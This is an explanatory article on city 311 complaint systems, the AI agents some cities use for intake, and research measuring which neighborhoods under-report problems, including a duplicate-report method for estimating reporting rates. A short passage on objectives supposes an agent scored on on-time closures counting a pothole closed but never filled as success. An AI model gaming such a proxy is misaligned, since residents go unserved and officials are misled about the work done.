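# Duplicate Complaints and Triage Objectives: How AI Agents That Process Public Requests Can Shift Services Between Neighborhoods

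## How complaint systems work and what an AI agent does in them

A 311 system is a city's service for taking non-emergency requests. In many North American cities, people dial 311 or use a website or phone app to report a pothole, a dead street light, rats in an alley or an apartment without heat. The city records the problem, sends it to the responsible department, and closes the record once the department has finished with it. Over the past few years, cities have begun to use AI agents in this process. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out steps of a task by itself. It can question a caller, choose a category and fill in the request form, whereas older software could only display the form.

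Chicago's 311, in operation since 1999, receives between 2.2 and 2.3 million requests a year, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process*. Its 2025 budget provided for 53 communications operators. New York completed 3.77 million service requests in fiscal year 2025, up from 3.4 million two years earlier. New York City's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report* also lists 17.4 million calls and 2.5 million mobile app contacts for that year, so most contacts with 311 end without a service request, often because people only want an answer.

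### One report, from first call to closure

Suppose a street tree in Chicago begins to lean over the sidewalk. What happens next follows the general procedure in the inspector general's audit.

A passer-by reports the tree by phone, on the city's website, in its app, or through the office of the local alderperson, who sits on the city council. City employees file requests in the same system when they notice a problem on the job. Whoever files must put the tree in one of the city's predefined categories. Chicago offers more than 60 types of service, and the software, a Salesforce product, gives each request a tracking number. A problem that fits no category may not get a number. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation* (2026), Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, recounts phoning New York's 311 in September 2026 with a question about a municipal identity card. The operator could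 not open a case because there was no category for the card. The question could only go forward as program feedback, with a reply due in 14 business days.

Routing means assigning a report to a category and to the department that will handle it. For some types of request, Chicago's software picks the department automatically, so the category a passer-by chooses largely determines where the report goes. If someone reports a tree that is about to fall as a routine trimming request, the report may start in the wrong queue.

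Deduplication means finding reports about the same incident and merging, linking or closing them. Chicago's software automatically combines reports, which city staff call "coupling", when, for example, their addresses match exactly. An update to the original report then appears on all of them. An exact match can fail if a neighbor reports the same tree under the house number next door. The 311 staff told the auditors that the software frequently misses duplicates, and that a department then has to respond to each report separately unless someone couples them by hand. Only a few people in each department can do this, and field crews cannot.

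The department handles triage, which means deciding which incidents get attention first. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) lists urgency, severity of risk, financial cost and a vehicle's distance from the site as examples of criteria a triage system might apply, but does not list the number of reports. In Chicago, repeated requests have no effect on how fast a department responds, although many residents believe they do, according to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General. The repeated requests also flood departments with records to sort.

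An inspector then looks at the tree. The city tracks each step of its response as a work order, so if the tree has to come down, the removal becomes another work order for a crew. Each type of work order has a service level agreement (SLA), the time within which the department aims to respond. These targets are easy to misread because the website at first shows only the target for the first work order. For a sewer cave-in, that first target is 20 days, but the targets for the whole series add up to 110 days. The department that completes the last work order closes the request.

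All these clocks start with the report, so if the tree had been leaning for three weeks before anyone called, those weeks do not count toward any SLA. End-to-end delay, the time from an incident's start to its repair, includes them and is what matters to someone walking under the tree.

### Reports, incidents and reporters

A report is one message from one person about a problem. An incident is the problem itself, whether or not anyone has reported it. Cities repair incidents, but their databases hold reports, which can quickly stop matching the incidents.

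Suppose a woman reports a leaning tree on Monday, and her neighbor reports it on Tuesday. On Friday the woman reports it again because nothing has happened. On Saturday a man reports a broken limb hanging from another tree two doors down. The database now has four tree reports from one short stretch of street in a single week, but they come from three people and describe two incidents. The Monday report is the natural choice for the primary report, which represents the whole group after a merge. The Tuesday and Friday reports are duplicate reports, meaning later reports of an incident that someone has already reported.

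Those two duplicates carry different information. The neighbor is a second witness, whose call is some evidence that the tree is conspicuous or alarming. The woman's second message adds no witness, but it shows that the tree was still leaning on Friday and may mention that the lean has got worse. A system that keeps only the primary report would lose these updates. Saturday's report looks like a duplicate by place, date and category but concerns a different problem, the hanging limb. Treating it as a duplicate would be a false merge, and the limb could then stay up after the crew deals with the leaning tree and closes the group.

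Location alone cannot establish whether reports are duplicates. The Chicago auditors count reports as duplicates when several people complain about the same problem at the same or nearby addresses within a limited time, or when one person repeats a complaint. Someone has to decide what distance counts as nearby and how long the time limit should be. Even a matching address proves little in an apartment building, where one tenant's heat can be back on while a neighbor's is still off.

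When a city council moves a tree crew from one district to another, residents can see the choice and object to it. The crew may also move when a programmer widens the matching window or a manager tells the software to sort by number of reports, because neighborhoods differ in how readily they report problems. Nobody would call either setting a decision about neighborhoods. The central question is therefore which steps between the first call and the closed record can change who gets served without anyone choosing that result.

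### What public-facing agents do in late 2026

An AI agent's effect on a complaint system depends partly on how much of the work the city gives it. An agent that answers a question leaves the city's records unchanged. One that files a request creates a report and assigns it a category. One that decides that two reports match, or that one of them can wait, changes what happens to reports residents have already made. Cities and vendors call software at any of these levels an "agent", so it is necessary to check what each tool can do.

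Several government AI agents only answer questions. Maricopa County, Arizona, launched an assistant named Mari in June 2026, and people had asked it more than 12,000 questions by the end of August, according to Quinlan's *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (2026). About 14% concerned property taxes and almost 8% pet adoption. The City of Toronto's *311 Toronto* page offers a trial version of a similar assistant and directs people with personal matters to live staff. New York's MyCity chatbot also answered questions, drawing on 311's help articles, until the city shut it down in February 2026. A wrong answer from such a tool can do harm, for instance by persuading someone that the city does not handle their problem, but it does not affect anyone else's report.

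In Riverside, California, people who call 311 press 1 for a city employee or 2 for Rivy, an AI agent that can answer questions, submit or track a request and check for power outages. Its answers come from the city's website, according to a vendor's page, Druid AI's *City of Riverside Launches Rivy*. An early review in The Raincross Gazette's *Riverside Introduces New AI Assistant to Website* found the web version helpful for quick, simple questions but not ready to replace a person for a real problem. Callers seem to agree, since Rivy has handled 8,919 calls while city operators answered about 129,000, which puts Rivy's share at roughly 6.5% of the total, according to TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026). At that share, even a badly biased agent would have limited influence on the city's overall workload. It would have more influence in a city that made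 the agent the only way to reach 311. Riverside's chief innovation officer, George Khalil, said other public agencies had received complaints after making an agent the only option.

In Cincinnati, an automated chat assistant also files requests, but trained staff confirm the department before service begins. The city introduced the assistant in March 2026 with a company called Aurelian. For a bulk pickup, it asks for the item details, address and preferred dates, then creates the service request. The City of Cincinnati's *ECC Launches First-In-Region Chat Technology for 311 City Services* (2026) explains that requests from the older app and website went straight to departments, so a resident who picked the wrong type could send a request to the wrong place and wait while staff rerouted it. Here, automated intake came with more human review of routing than before. The assistant also makes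 a crude check for urgency, prompting users to contact 911 when it recognizes certain keywords that may indicate an emergency.

The most ambitious claims concern Kyle, a fast-growing suburb of Austin, Texas, which runs its 311 on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. In a customer story, Salesforce reports that residents have submitted more than 12,000 requests, nearly 90% of users got an answer or a resolution on their first call, and the average request takes less than two and a half days. It does not break these figures down by neighborhood or type of problem. The story opens with a pothole that the assistant city manager reported and the city patched by the next morning. The story is more useful on routing. A few weeks after launch, the city had to change where some reports went, because a vehicle abandoned by the roadside needs different handling from a junked car on someone's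 lawn. Salesforce describes the system as "AI-driven", but its account covers intake, routing and tracking, and does not mention any agent that merges duplicates or ranks the remaining requests.

New York's 311 app applies AI earlier, while the user is still looking for the right form. Since December 2025, a feature called Smart Select has let people upload a photo and receive suggestions of matching request types. The user picks one and gets a partly completed form. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation classes the tool's autonomy as "informative", the lowest level on its scale. This is fair in that the user makes the choice, but the user can choose only from what the app offers. *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a resident who opened the app after a foul smell filled his building at midnight. The app sent him straight to an AI "Smart Search",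 and he saw no other option. He typed "sewer backup" and did not get the right result. This is a single account and gives no failure rate. But a person who gives up on the search leaves no service request, whereas a misrouted report can still be rerouted.

Raleigh, North Carolina, gives its agents more independence than any of these cities, though not yet with residents. Its agents resolve nearly half of city employees' IT support requests without human help, as Andrews reports in *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services* (2026), and the city wants to offer them to residents next. Success with IT requests is weak evidence that the agents would handle residents' complaints well, because residents do not all have the same access to the system, and a complaint about a street tree requires sending a crew to the site.

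The decisions that matter most here are which reports are duplicates and which get priority. Apart from Cincinnati's keyword prompt, none of the accounts of Kyle, Cincinnati, Raleigh, Riverside or New York's app describes an agent making either decision about residents' reports. The nearest case is a tool at New York's Department of Environmental Protection, which takes complaints from the public about vehicles idling illegally. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) describes how the tool analyzes submitted pictures and videos and recommends whether a violation occurred. Staff can reject the recommendation, and the department says it is still reviewing the tool. Assessing whether a complaint is valid is close to triage, but the tool doesn't match complaints with each other or rank them.

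New York City already uses machine learning to rank child welfare cases. Its child welfare agency can give an extra quality review to only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and a model selects the ones it predicts are most likely to involve severe harm to a child.

Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) notes that New York is one of a few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use. Its list for 2025 has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. The departments for housing, parks and sanitation, which handle many complaints, each reported none. They may still use software that merges or sorts reports, because the reporting law covers machine learning, predictive analytics and similar methods, and the city's guidance says that a system applying pre-determined criteria does not qualify. A rule that merges every report with the same address,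 for example, would not need to appear on the list.

Chicago's coupling is a rule of that kind, and it decides on duplicates, though it is nothing like an agent. Salesforce supplies the software for both Chicago's rule and Kyle's agent, so a city that wanted to combine the two would have existing software to build on. The shared supplier does not show that any city has done so.

### Objectives and proxies

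Once an agent does make such decisions, the results depend heavily on its objective, the quantity it is built or trained to raise or lower. Raleigh has set a target of resolving 85% of IT support requests without human intervention. If engineers adjusted the agents to reach that target, the share of requests resolved without human intervention would be the agents' objective.

When a city can't easily measure what it cares about, it often uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. When someone in Riverside asked how accurate Rivy was, the answer was that about 75% of its calls stayed with the assistant instead of going to a live operator. TechSpot reads the other 25% as people who lacked confidence in the answers or no longer wanted to talk to a machine. Both explanations are plausible, so the transfer rate, though easy to collect, doesn't measure accuracy. A caller may ask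 for an operator after a correct answer because he prefers to talk to a person, and another may believe a wrong answer and hang up satisfied.

A misspecified objective is one that a system can meet without achieving the real goal. The Chicago audit includes a pothole request that the city marked as completed although nobody had filled the pothole. A staff note, hidden from the public, gave road construction as the reason. The decision may have been sensible, but an agent told to raise the share of requests closed on time would count that record as a success, and closing records is easier than filling potholes. The score would also omit unreported incidents, because the deadline clock starts only when a report arrives.

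## Which neighborhoods report less, and how researchers know

Suppose a city receives ten complaints about broken street lights in one month from each of two neighborhoods of equal size. One neighborhood has 20 lights out and its residents report half of them, while the other has 100 out and its residents report one in ten. The city's complaint records look the same for both. If a third neighborhood sends no complaints, its lights may all work, or its residents may not report the broken ones.

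Under-reporting means fewer or later reports than the same problems would draw elsewhere. To measure it, researchers need a record of the problems themselves, which they call ground truth. Cities rarely have one, because much of what they know about boilers, drains and fallen trees comes from complaints. A map of complaints per resident therefore reflects both how bad conditions are and how readily people complain, and more years of complaints won't separate the two.

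To estimate which neighborhoods report less, researchers have to add information from other sources or make an assumption. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses the timing of duplicate reports about the same incident. Other studies use the condition of buildings, floods in adjacent areas, or inspectors' scores for streets and parks.

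### Comparing complaints with expected conditions

New York landlords must keep apartments at 68 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer on cold days from October through May, and tenants without heat or hot water can complain to 311. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) compared these complaints with the number they would expect from each building's condition. They trained a model to predict which buildings would have a heating or hot water violation, then checked how many complaints had come from those buildings. By this comparison, the under-reporting buildings were in neighborhoods with more minority residents, more unemployment and more people with limited English. Rents and incomes were higher around the over-reporting buildings.

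The problem with this method is that inspectors in New York mostly visit a building after someone complains, as Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*. A building whose tenants never call has little chance of a recorded violation, however cold it gets. If many buildings of one type are like that, a model trained on violations will rate the type as sound and predict few complaints from it, so the method could miss the tenants who report least.

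Boxer and colleagues, who include Kontokosta and Hong, did without violations. They took 1,636,248 records of heat and hot water complaints from buildings with at least two apartments, covering October 2010 to May 2018. One of their two analyses estimates how often a building has a heating problem and nobody calls all season. It combines the chance that a building has a problem, which depends on its age, depth, basement and other physical traits, with the chance that any one apartment calls about it, which depends on who lives in the neighborhood. If each apartment has a chance p of calling and the building has u apartments, then

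P(at least one call, given a problem) = 1 − (1 − p)^u

A season without calls is much better evidence of working heat in a large building than in a small one, because more apartments could have reported a problem. In the fitted model, with every trait at its average, a building has an 18% chance of a heating problem in a season, and each apartment in an affected building has a 7.7% chance of calling. A problem therefore has about a 21% chance of producing a call in a three-apartment building and about an 80% chance in a 20-apartment building. If no one calls all season, the chance that the building had an unreported problem is about 15% for the smaller building and 4% for the larger one.

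Nobody knows which of the buildings without complaints were cold, so the researchers fitted the model with a procedure called expectation-maximization. The program uses its current estimates to calculate how likely each of these buildings is to have had a problem. It then uses those likelihoods to re-estimate both chances, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

The results do not show simply that poor neighborhoods report less. The odds that someone in an apartment called about a problem were about 14% lower where the share of residents who vote was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above average. They were 13% lower where more households had children and 8% lower where more residents were over 70. Calling was also less common where rents were higher and where more speakers of Asian languages had limited English. The odds were about 42%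 higher where the Black share of the population was one standard deviation higher.

Those percentages depend on the model's assumption that a building's physical traits explain whether its heat fails, while neighborhood traits affect only whether people call. If landlords in some neighborhoods neglect boilers more than the building's age and size would suggest, the additional heating failures produce more calls, which the model attributes to residents' readiness to complain. Boxer and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the results for neighborhoods with a larger Black share. They note that Black New Yorkers more often live in large buildings with lower rents, and they connect these neighborhoods with more frequent and possibly more serious heating problems.

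Their other analysis counts calls only from buildings where someone called. When the heat comes back on, the city closes all of a building's open heat complaints with the same date. The researchers used the time from the first call to that date to estimate how long the problem lasted. They divided each building's calls by the number of apartments and the number of days, then ranked the building against others of similar size with problems of similar length. For instance, they ranked buildings with four to seven apartments and eight to 15 days of heat problems only against each other.

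Neighborhoods with significantly low rankings clustered in Queens and the Rockaways. Older residents, children, higher rents and limited English were again associated with fewer calls, and a larger Black population with more. Limited English among Spanish speakers was associated with fewer calls per apartment in this analysis, but with a higher chance of calling in the analysis of silent buildings. The researchers suspect that large buildings explain the difference, because someone in a large building nearly always calls.

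These effects are small. On a ranking from 0 to 100, a one-standard-deviation increase in the Black share moves a building up by about 1.5 points, and the other traits move it by less than one point. The estimate of duration is also incomplete because it counts only from the first call. If tenants were cold for a week before anyone called, that week isn't counted, and their calls per day may look normal.

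One block group on Staten Island has three apartment buildings for elderly people, with a total of 265 apartments, but residents made only 12 heat complaints over the whole study period. The buildings have physical traits associated with heating problems, so the model estimates a high chance that some problems went unreported. This would be a sensible place to send an inspector, but the apartments may have been warm, since the study includes no inspection of them.

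### Inferring unreported floods from nearby tracts

Floodwater spreads between neighboring tracts, unlike heating problems, which stay within a building. If residents report flooding in every tract around one with no reports, that tract probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model To Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) turns this idea into a method for finding floods that nobody reported.

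They used street flooding reports after Hurricane Ida hit New York in September 2021. The map had 2,221 census tracts, areas that typically hold a few thousand people. In about the first four hours of the storm, residents of 177 tracts reported a flood, and the researchers fitted their models to those early reports. They tested the predictions on the later reports, which came from 346 tracts.

Each tract in the model has a hidden state, flooded or dry, and a chance of producing a report if it is flooded. Dry tracts never produce reports. The hidden states follow an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets and in which adjacent points tend to agree. For a tract i,

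P(i flooded, given its neighbors) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

where S adds 1 for each flooded neighbor and subtracts 1 for each dry one, θ₀ sets how common flooding is, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbors agree. The estimate of θ₁ was 0.15. At that value, switching one neighbor from dry to flooded multiplies the odds that the tract is flooded by about 1.8. The chance of a report varies with population, income, education, race, age and the share of renters.

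After pooling Ida with two other storms, the researchers estimated that a flood was 24% more likely to produce a report for white residents than for Black residents, 18% more likely than for Hispanic residents, and 12% more likely than for Asian residents, averaging across the tracts where each group lives. They then imagined a city sending inspectors to 100 tracts with no reports. When the model allowed the chance of reporting to differ between tracts, the inspections reached non-white residents and people without a high school diploma roughly in proportion to their share of the population. The inspections reached these groups less when the model assumed the same chance of reporting in every tract.

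No record of the actual floods exists to check these estimates against. In simulations, where the researchers created the floods themselves, the model that let the chance of reporting vary between tracts did better than the model that used a single chance. Given one flooded and one dry tract, it rated the flooded one as more likely to be flooded 64% of the time, compared with 52% for the other model and 50% for guessing. For the real storm, the researchers instead tested how well the models predicted later reports, and the two scored almost the same, 0.680 and 0.682. Both beat simpler methods, which supports using data from neighboring tracts. But the near tie gives little support to the estimated racial gaps in reporting, which rest mainly on the model's assumptions.

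Segregation makes those assumptions less reliable. When residents across a whole district of adjoining tracts are slow to report flooding, a tract with no reports may be surrounded by others with none, and the map looks the same as if the district were dry. High ground causes the opposite mistake, because a dry tract on a hill among flooded ones looks like a flooded tract whose residents didn't report. The researchers acknowledge that they did not model shared drains or local weather, and they suggest adding flood sensors.

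### Using inspections as the yardstick

Inspectors who follow a schedule check streets and parks whether or not anyone has complained, so their scores are the closest thing most cities have to a record of actual conditions. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2021) used scores from Kansas City, Missouri, where inspectors had rated 29,884 stretches of street from 0 to 100. Kontokosta and Hong divided the city into 500-meter squares and calculated how many street complaints should have come from each between 2014 and 2017, given its pavement scores, miles of street and number of properties. In this calculation, a score of 40 counts as three times as much need as a score of 80.

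The researchers classified 407 squares as under-reporting and 583 as over-reporting. Median income was $35,626 in the under-reporting squares and $76,768 in the over-reporting ones, and Black residents made up 55% and 11% of their populations, respectively. Average pavement scores were in the 40s in the under-reporting squares and 68 in the over-reporting ones. In a city survey, people in the under-reporting areas were also less satisfied with their streets. About 19% of pothole complaints from over-reporting areas were duplicates or concerned potholes outside the city's responsibility, compared with less than 4% elsewhere.

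Part of the gap in pavement scores comes from how under-reporting is calculated. Bad pavement raises the expected number of complaints, so a square with bad streets needs more complaints to avoid being labeled under-reporting. The calculation also counts properties instead of households, although vacant properties have no residents to complain and were nearly five times as common in the under-reporting squares. The scores also date from 2018, after the complaints, so if complaining gets streets repaved, areas that complained a lot would have better scores as a result.

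*Potholes, 311 reports, and a theory of heterogeneous resident demand*, a Houston study, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on an estimate of how many reports to expect. It found that poorer tracts and those with more Black or Hispanic residents were more likely to have potholes but had fewer 311 reports. That combination is hard to explain without under-reporting.

Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined inspections and complaints on a much larger scale. They used 9,615,863 New York reports of 139 types from 2021 to 2023 and 1,041,415 inspection ratings. The ratings covered only five types: streets, parks, rodents, food establishments and consumer complaints about businesses. For rodents, the city inspects both in response to complaints and block by block on a schedule, but it doesn't record which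 visits were scheduled. The researchers kept the visits that came in clusters, since those were probably scheduled.

Their model is a graph neural network, a machine learning system that passes information between connected points, here census tracts that share a border. It learns to predict each tract's inspection rating for each type of problem, and at the same time learns how the chance of at least one report in a week depends on that rating and on the tract's population. Where inspectors have rated a type of problem, the model can distinguish between a good street and a bad one that nobody reports. It can't do this for the 134 types without ratings, such as noise complaints, so it uses the average reporting pattern of the five rated types (streets, parks, rats, restaurants and shops).

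The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six. Its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. A version trained on reports alone had a correlation of just 0.10, which suggests that a city relying on complaint counts could seriously misjudge where its problems are.

A version trained on inspections alone reached 0.52, so adding more than nine million reports hardly changed the accuracy. When the researchers removed most of the ratings, reports helped fill the gap for rodents but added little for the other four types. The rodent result may not hold in other cities. In Washington, D.C., Casey, Wilson and Yokum found in 2018 that rodent reports did not accurately predict what inspectors would find.

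### Where the findings agree and where they conflict

The evidence on streets is mostly consistent. In Kansas City and Houston, poorer areas with more minority residents have worse pavement but make fewer complaints, and the New York flood study finds a racial gap in the same direction. In Dallas, lower-income communities were less likely to complain about noise, according to the Toronto publication The Local, though this alone doesn't show whether they had less noise.

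Two studies of heat and hot water complaints in New York disagree about which neighborhoods under-report. The 2017 study found under-reporting in neighborhoods with more minority residents and over-reporting where rents were higher. The 2025 study found fewer reports where rents were higher and more where the Black population was larger, and only limited English remained a fairly consistent sign of under-reporting. The studies cover the same city and problem and share two researchers, so the choice of method probably explains much of the difference. The later study has more data and does not depend on violations that follow complaints. I would not extend its findings beyond heating, and the paper warns against applying them to other problems or cities.

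Studies also disagree about renters. Agostini and colleagues find that residents report floods less where more households rent, while Balachandar and colleagues find more reports where more households rent, given the same inspection rating. Homeowners might report flooded streets more because they have a house to protect, but neither study tests this.

Greater need can also produce more complaints from poor areas, as it did in some of the older research that Kontokosta and Hong review. In Detroit and Houston, Vedlitz, Dyer and Durand found in 1980 that residents contacted local government more often where incomes and rents were lower. Jones and colleagues had proposed in 1977 that contact peaks in middle-income areas, because residents of the poorest areas have the most need but know least about whom to call, while residents of the richest know whom to call but need little. Sharp's 1984 study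 of Kansas City also found more contact from worse-off areas, and she reasoned that a central complaint office had made everyone about equally aware of where to call.

In the newer Kansas City data, poorer areas likewise devote a larger share of their complaints to property conditions, such as dangerous buildings. Kontokosta and Hong conclude that residents with serious problems report those first and leave potholes unreported. But the share would also be larger if these residents made no more property complaints than anyone else and fewer complaints about streets.

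Data Collaborative for Justice's *Understanding NYC's 311 Data* (2020) notes that 311 requests partly reflect whether residents are willing to settle matters informally, by talking to neighbors or going through a block association. A tenant with a cold radiator, for example, might call 311 only after the building manager has ignored several messages. Formal complaints can therefore be most common where people have the least faith in informal solutions. Boxer and colleagues suggest that in expensive buildings, responsive managers may fix the heat before anyone calls the city. If so, some of the under-reporting they measure in high-rent areas reflects problems that were already fixed, and extra inspections there would be wasted.

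Studies also disagree on whether 311 use reflects civic engagement. In Boston, Harvard Kennedy School (2026) found that 311 use goes with higher civic engagement. White and Trump (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of 311 Data*, found fewer calls where voter turnout and census return rates were higher, but more calls where campaign donations were higher. They caution against using calls as a general measure of participation without good data on neighborhood conditions. Xie, McDowall and Houlihan's *Are High-Immigrant Neighborhoods Disadvantaged in Seeking Local Government Services?* describes the evidence as mixed on whether 311 narrows the gap between government and disadvantaged communities, including immigrant neighborhoods.

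### Why correlations with income and race do not show causes

Balachandar and colleagues estimated how each of six tract traits relates to reporting, first separately and then with all six together. A positive estimate means that residents of tracts with higher values of that trait are more likely to report a problem when inspectors give the same rating.

| Trait of the tract | Alone | All six together |
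|---|---|---|
| Population density | 0.250 | 0.148 |
| Median income | 0.173 | −0.126 |
| Share with a bachelor's degree | 0.159 | 0.234 |
| Share of households that rent | 0.115 | 0.174 |
| Median age | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Share of white residents | 0.093 | −0.072 |

The associations for income and white share change sign once the other traits are accounted for. Taken alone, an income one standard deviation above average goes with about 19% higher odds of a report. Among tracts that are alike in education and the other traits, it goes with about 12% lower odds. Richer tracts tend to have more graduates, so the first figure partly reflects whatever goes with education. Neither column shows causes, because adding another trait, such as language or the quality of landlords, could change the numbers again. The results for white share are also unsettled, since in the flood study a larger white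 share still went with more reporting after the researchers accounted for five other traits.

The figures also describe areas rather than individual callers. A tract with many graduates may send more reports because graduates call more, or because an active block association serves everyone there. Boxer and colleagues likewise note that their data on areas with many speakers of Asian languages can't show that any particular household there is less likely to call. The problem is worse for restaurant complaints, because the model uses the traits of people who live near the restaurant, while the diner who complains may live across town.

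Poor service may cause under-reporting. Someone who has reported the same pothole twice without result has little reason to try again, and someone who has lived with rats for years may no longer think of them as a reason to call. Kontokosta and Hong list low expectations of government and familiarity with bad conditions as possible reasons people don't report. A correlation between income and reporting would not distinguish residents who lacked time, didn't know about 311, couldn't use it in their language or had given up on it. Translation would help those who faced a language barrier, but those who had given up would need to see repairs.

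How readily residents report problems can change even when a neighborhood's population stays much the same. According to Kontokosta and Hong, O'Brien found that reporting in Boston rose significantly with advertising and outreach aimed at particular neighborhoods.

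## What duplicate reports reveal about urgency and reporting speed

The estimates described so far all relied on data besides complaints, such as pavement scores, building records or floods in the next tract. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg showed that complaint records alone are enough to measure how readily residents report problems, provided the city keeps the duplicates. Once someone reports a fallen branch, the city knows it is there, and researchers can track how soon others report it. If three more people report it over the next week, people who pass that spot report readily. If nobody else does in a month, either few people pass or those who do are slow to report. The first report can't be used this way because nobody knows how long the branch had been lying there.

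### Treating reports as random arrivals

In the model, an incident starts without anyone at the city knowing about it. Residents come across it and report it at random moments until it ends, usually because a crew fixes it. The reports follow a Poisson process, the standard mathematical description of independent events that occur at a steady average rate, such as calls arriving at a switchboard. Here the rate is λ, the average number of reports per day. In any short period the chance of a report is the same, no matter how many people have already called or how long ago the last one did. The chance that an incident goes t days without a report is

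P(no report in t days) = e^(−λt)

and the average wait for the first report is 1/λ. If λ is 0.1 per day, a fallen branch waits 10 days on average, and 37% of such branches still have no report after 10 days. If λ is 0.2, the average wait is five days, and 14% have no report after 10 days.

Because a Poisson process has no memory, the wait between the first and second reports follows the same distribution as the wait between the incident's start and the first report. The city can therefore use the time between reports, which it observes, to estimate how long the first report took to arrive, which it can't observe directly.

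### Two neighborhoods that look the same after deduplication

Suppose that every incident lasts exactly 10 days. Neighborhood A has 100 incidents and a reporting rate of 0.1 per day, while neighborhood B has 73 incidents and a rate of 0.2. On average, the city's records will look like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 73 |
| Chance that someone reports an incident | 63% | 86% |
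| Incidents on record after deduplication | 63 | 63 |
| All reports, with duplicates | 100 | 146 |
| Reports after the first | 37 | 83 |
| Days observed after the first report | 368 | 414 |
| Estimated λ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Incidents that nobody reports | 37 | 10 |

Neighborhood A has 27 more incidents than B, and nearly four times as many unreported ones. A manager who looks only at the deduplicated list will see 63 incidents in each neighborhood and might send each the same number of crews.

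The duplicates separate the two. The estimator divides the reports after the first by the days observed after the first, adding up over all incidents on record:

estimated λ = (sum of reports after the first) / (sum of days observed after the first)

For A this is 37/368, or 0.1, and for B it is 83/414, or 0.2. The calculation has to exclude each incident's first report because an incident enters the records only if it has one. If an analyst instead divided all the reports by 10 days for each incident on record, A's rate would be 0.16 and B's would be 0.23. B would appear to report 46% faster than A, when it actually reports twice as fast.

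To calculate the last row of the table, an analyst also needs to know that each incident lasts 10 days. The analyst can then calculate that A's records include 63% of its incidents, and that the total is therefore 100. Real incidents vary in how long they last, and Liu and colleagues estimate reporting rates and delays rather than the number of unreported incidents.

### Why the deduplicated record is not enough

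The two neighborhoods are an instance of a general result that the paper proves. Let Λ be the number of incidents that occur per day, and let F describe how long incidents last. An incident that lasts t days escapes all reports with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible lifetimes gives the share of incidents that nobody reports, so incidents enter the deduplicated record at a rate of

Λ′ = Λ × [1 − ∫ e^(−λt) dF(t)]

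A city can estimate Λ′ to any precision if it collects data for long enough. But many pairs of Λ and λ give the same Λ′, just as 100 incidents at the slower rate and 73 at the faster one both give 63.

Liu and colleagues also demonstrated the result in a simulation with five types of incident. Each incident drew reports at a rate of two a day, but the types occurred at different rates, from one to five incidents a day. Dividing the number of reports by the number of days gave "reporting rates" from 1.2 to 6.0, which reflected only how common each type was. The estimator that uses duplicates gave between 2.00 and 2.04 for every type.

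### When to start and stop counting

Choosing the end of the observation window is difficult because New York's parks department inspects a tree sooner if more people have reported it. The number of reports therefore affects how long reports are counted, which might distort the estimate.

The paper's main theorem shows that it does not, under two conditions. The window must open at or after the first report, at a time that does not otherwise depend on the reporting rate. It must close before the incident ends, and the decision to close it may depend on the reports so far but not on reports still to come. If M reports arrive in a window from s to e, the likelihood (the probability of the data for a given λ) then splits into two factors:

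L(λ) = { [λ(e − s)]^M × e^(−λ(e − s)) / M! } × f

The factor in braces is the Poisson probability of M reports in that many days. The other factor, f, covers when the window opened and closed and does not contain λ. An analyst can therefore ignore f when finding the most likely λ, which is the ratio used above.

Ending the window when an inspector comes out because of the third report satisfies these conditions. Ending it at the last report violates them, because nobody can know that a report is the last without knowing the future. It also leaves out the quiet days after that report, and in the simulation it produced estimates of about 9 when the true rate was 2. Ending the window just before the second report would be even worse because the count would always be zero.

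For New York, the researchers closed each window at the first inspection, the first work order or 100 days, whichever came first. The 100-day limit matters because a neighbor or a community group may clear a branch without telling the city. Counting the days after that, which would contain no reports, would make residents look slower to report than they were.

### What the method found in New York and Chicago

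The New York data contained 223,416 public requests about street trees from June 2017 to June 2020. The parks department records duplicates only for incidents it inspects, and it inspected 63% of the requests. After removing uninspected requests, repeat calls from the same person and incomplete records, the researchers had 81,638 incidents. In Chicago, they used 949,352 requests from March 2019 to July 2022 about potholes, street lights, signs, sewers, hydrants and similar problems. Chicago marks duplicates even while a request is open.

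Incidents differ, so the researchers let the rate depend on features of each one:

λ = exp(α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

For trees, the features include the category that the first caller chose, the inspector's risk score, the tree's size and condition, and the borough. Because the terms add up inside the exponential, each feature multiplies the rate. Take a hazardous tree in poor condition in Manhattan with the top risk score of 12. The baseline is −3.229, the hazard category adds 1.418, Manhattan adds 0.438 and the risk score adds about 0.607. The sum is −0.766, which gives 0.46 reports per day and an average delay of 2.2 days. The paper gives these examples of estimated reporting delays:

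| Incident | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, risk score 12 | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal tree damage, poor condition, risk score 9 | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, fair condition, risk score 5 | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents reported hazards at about 3.3 times the rate of illegal tree damage. Incidents with a risk score about two points higher, on a scale from 0 to 12, had a 27% higher reporting rate. In a version of the model with a separate term for each census tract, residents reported comparable incidents three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

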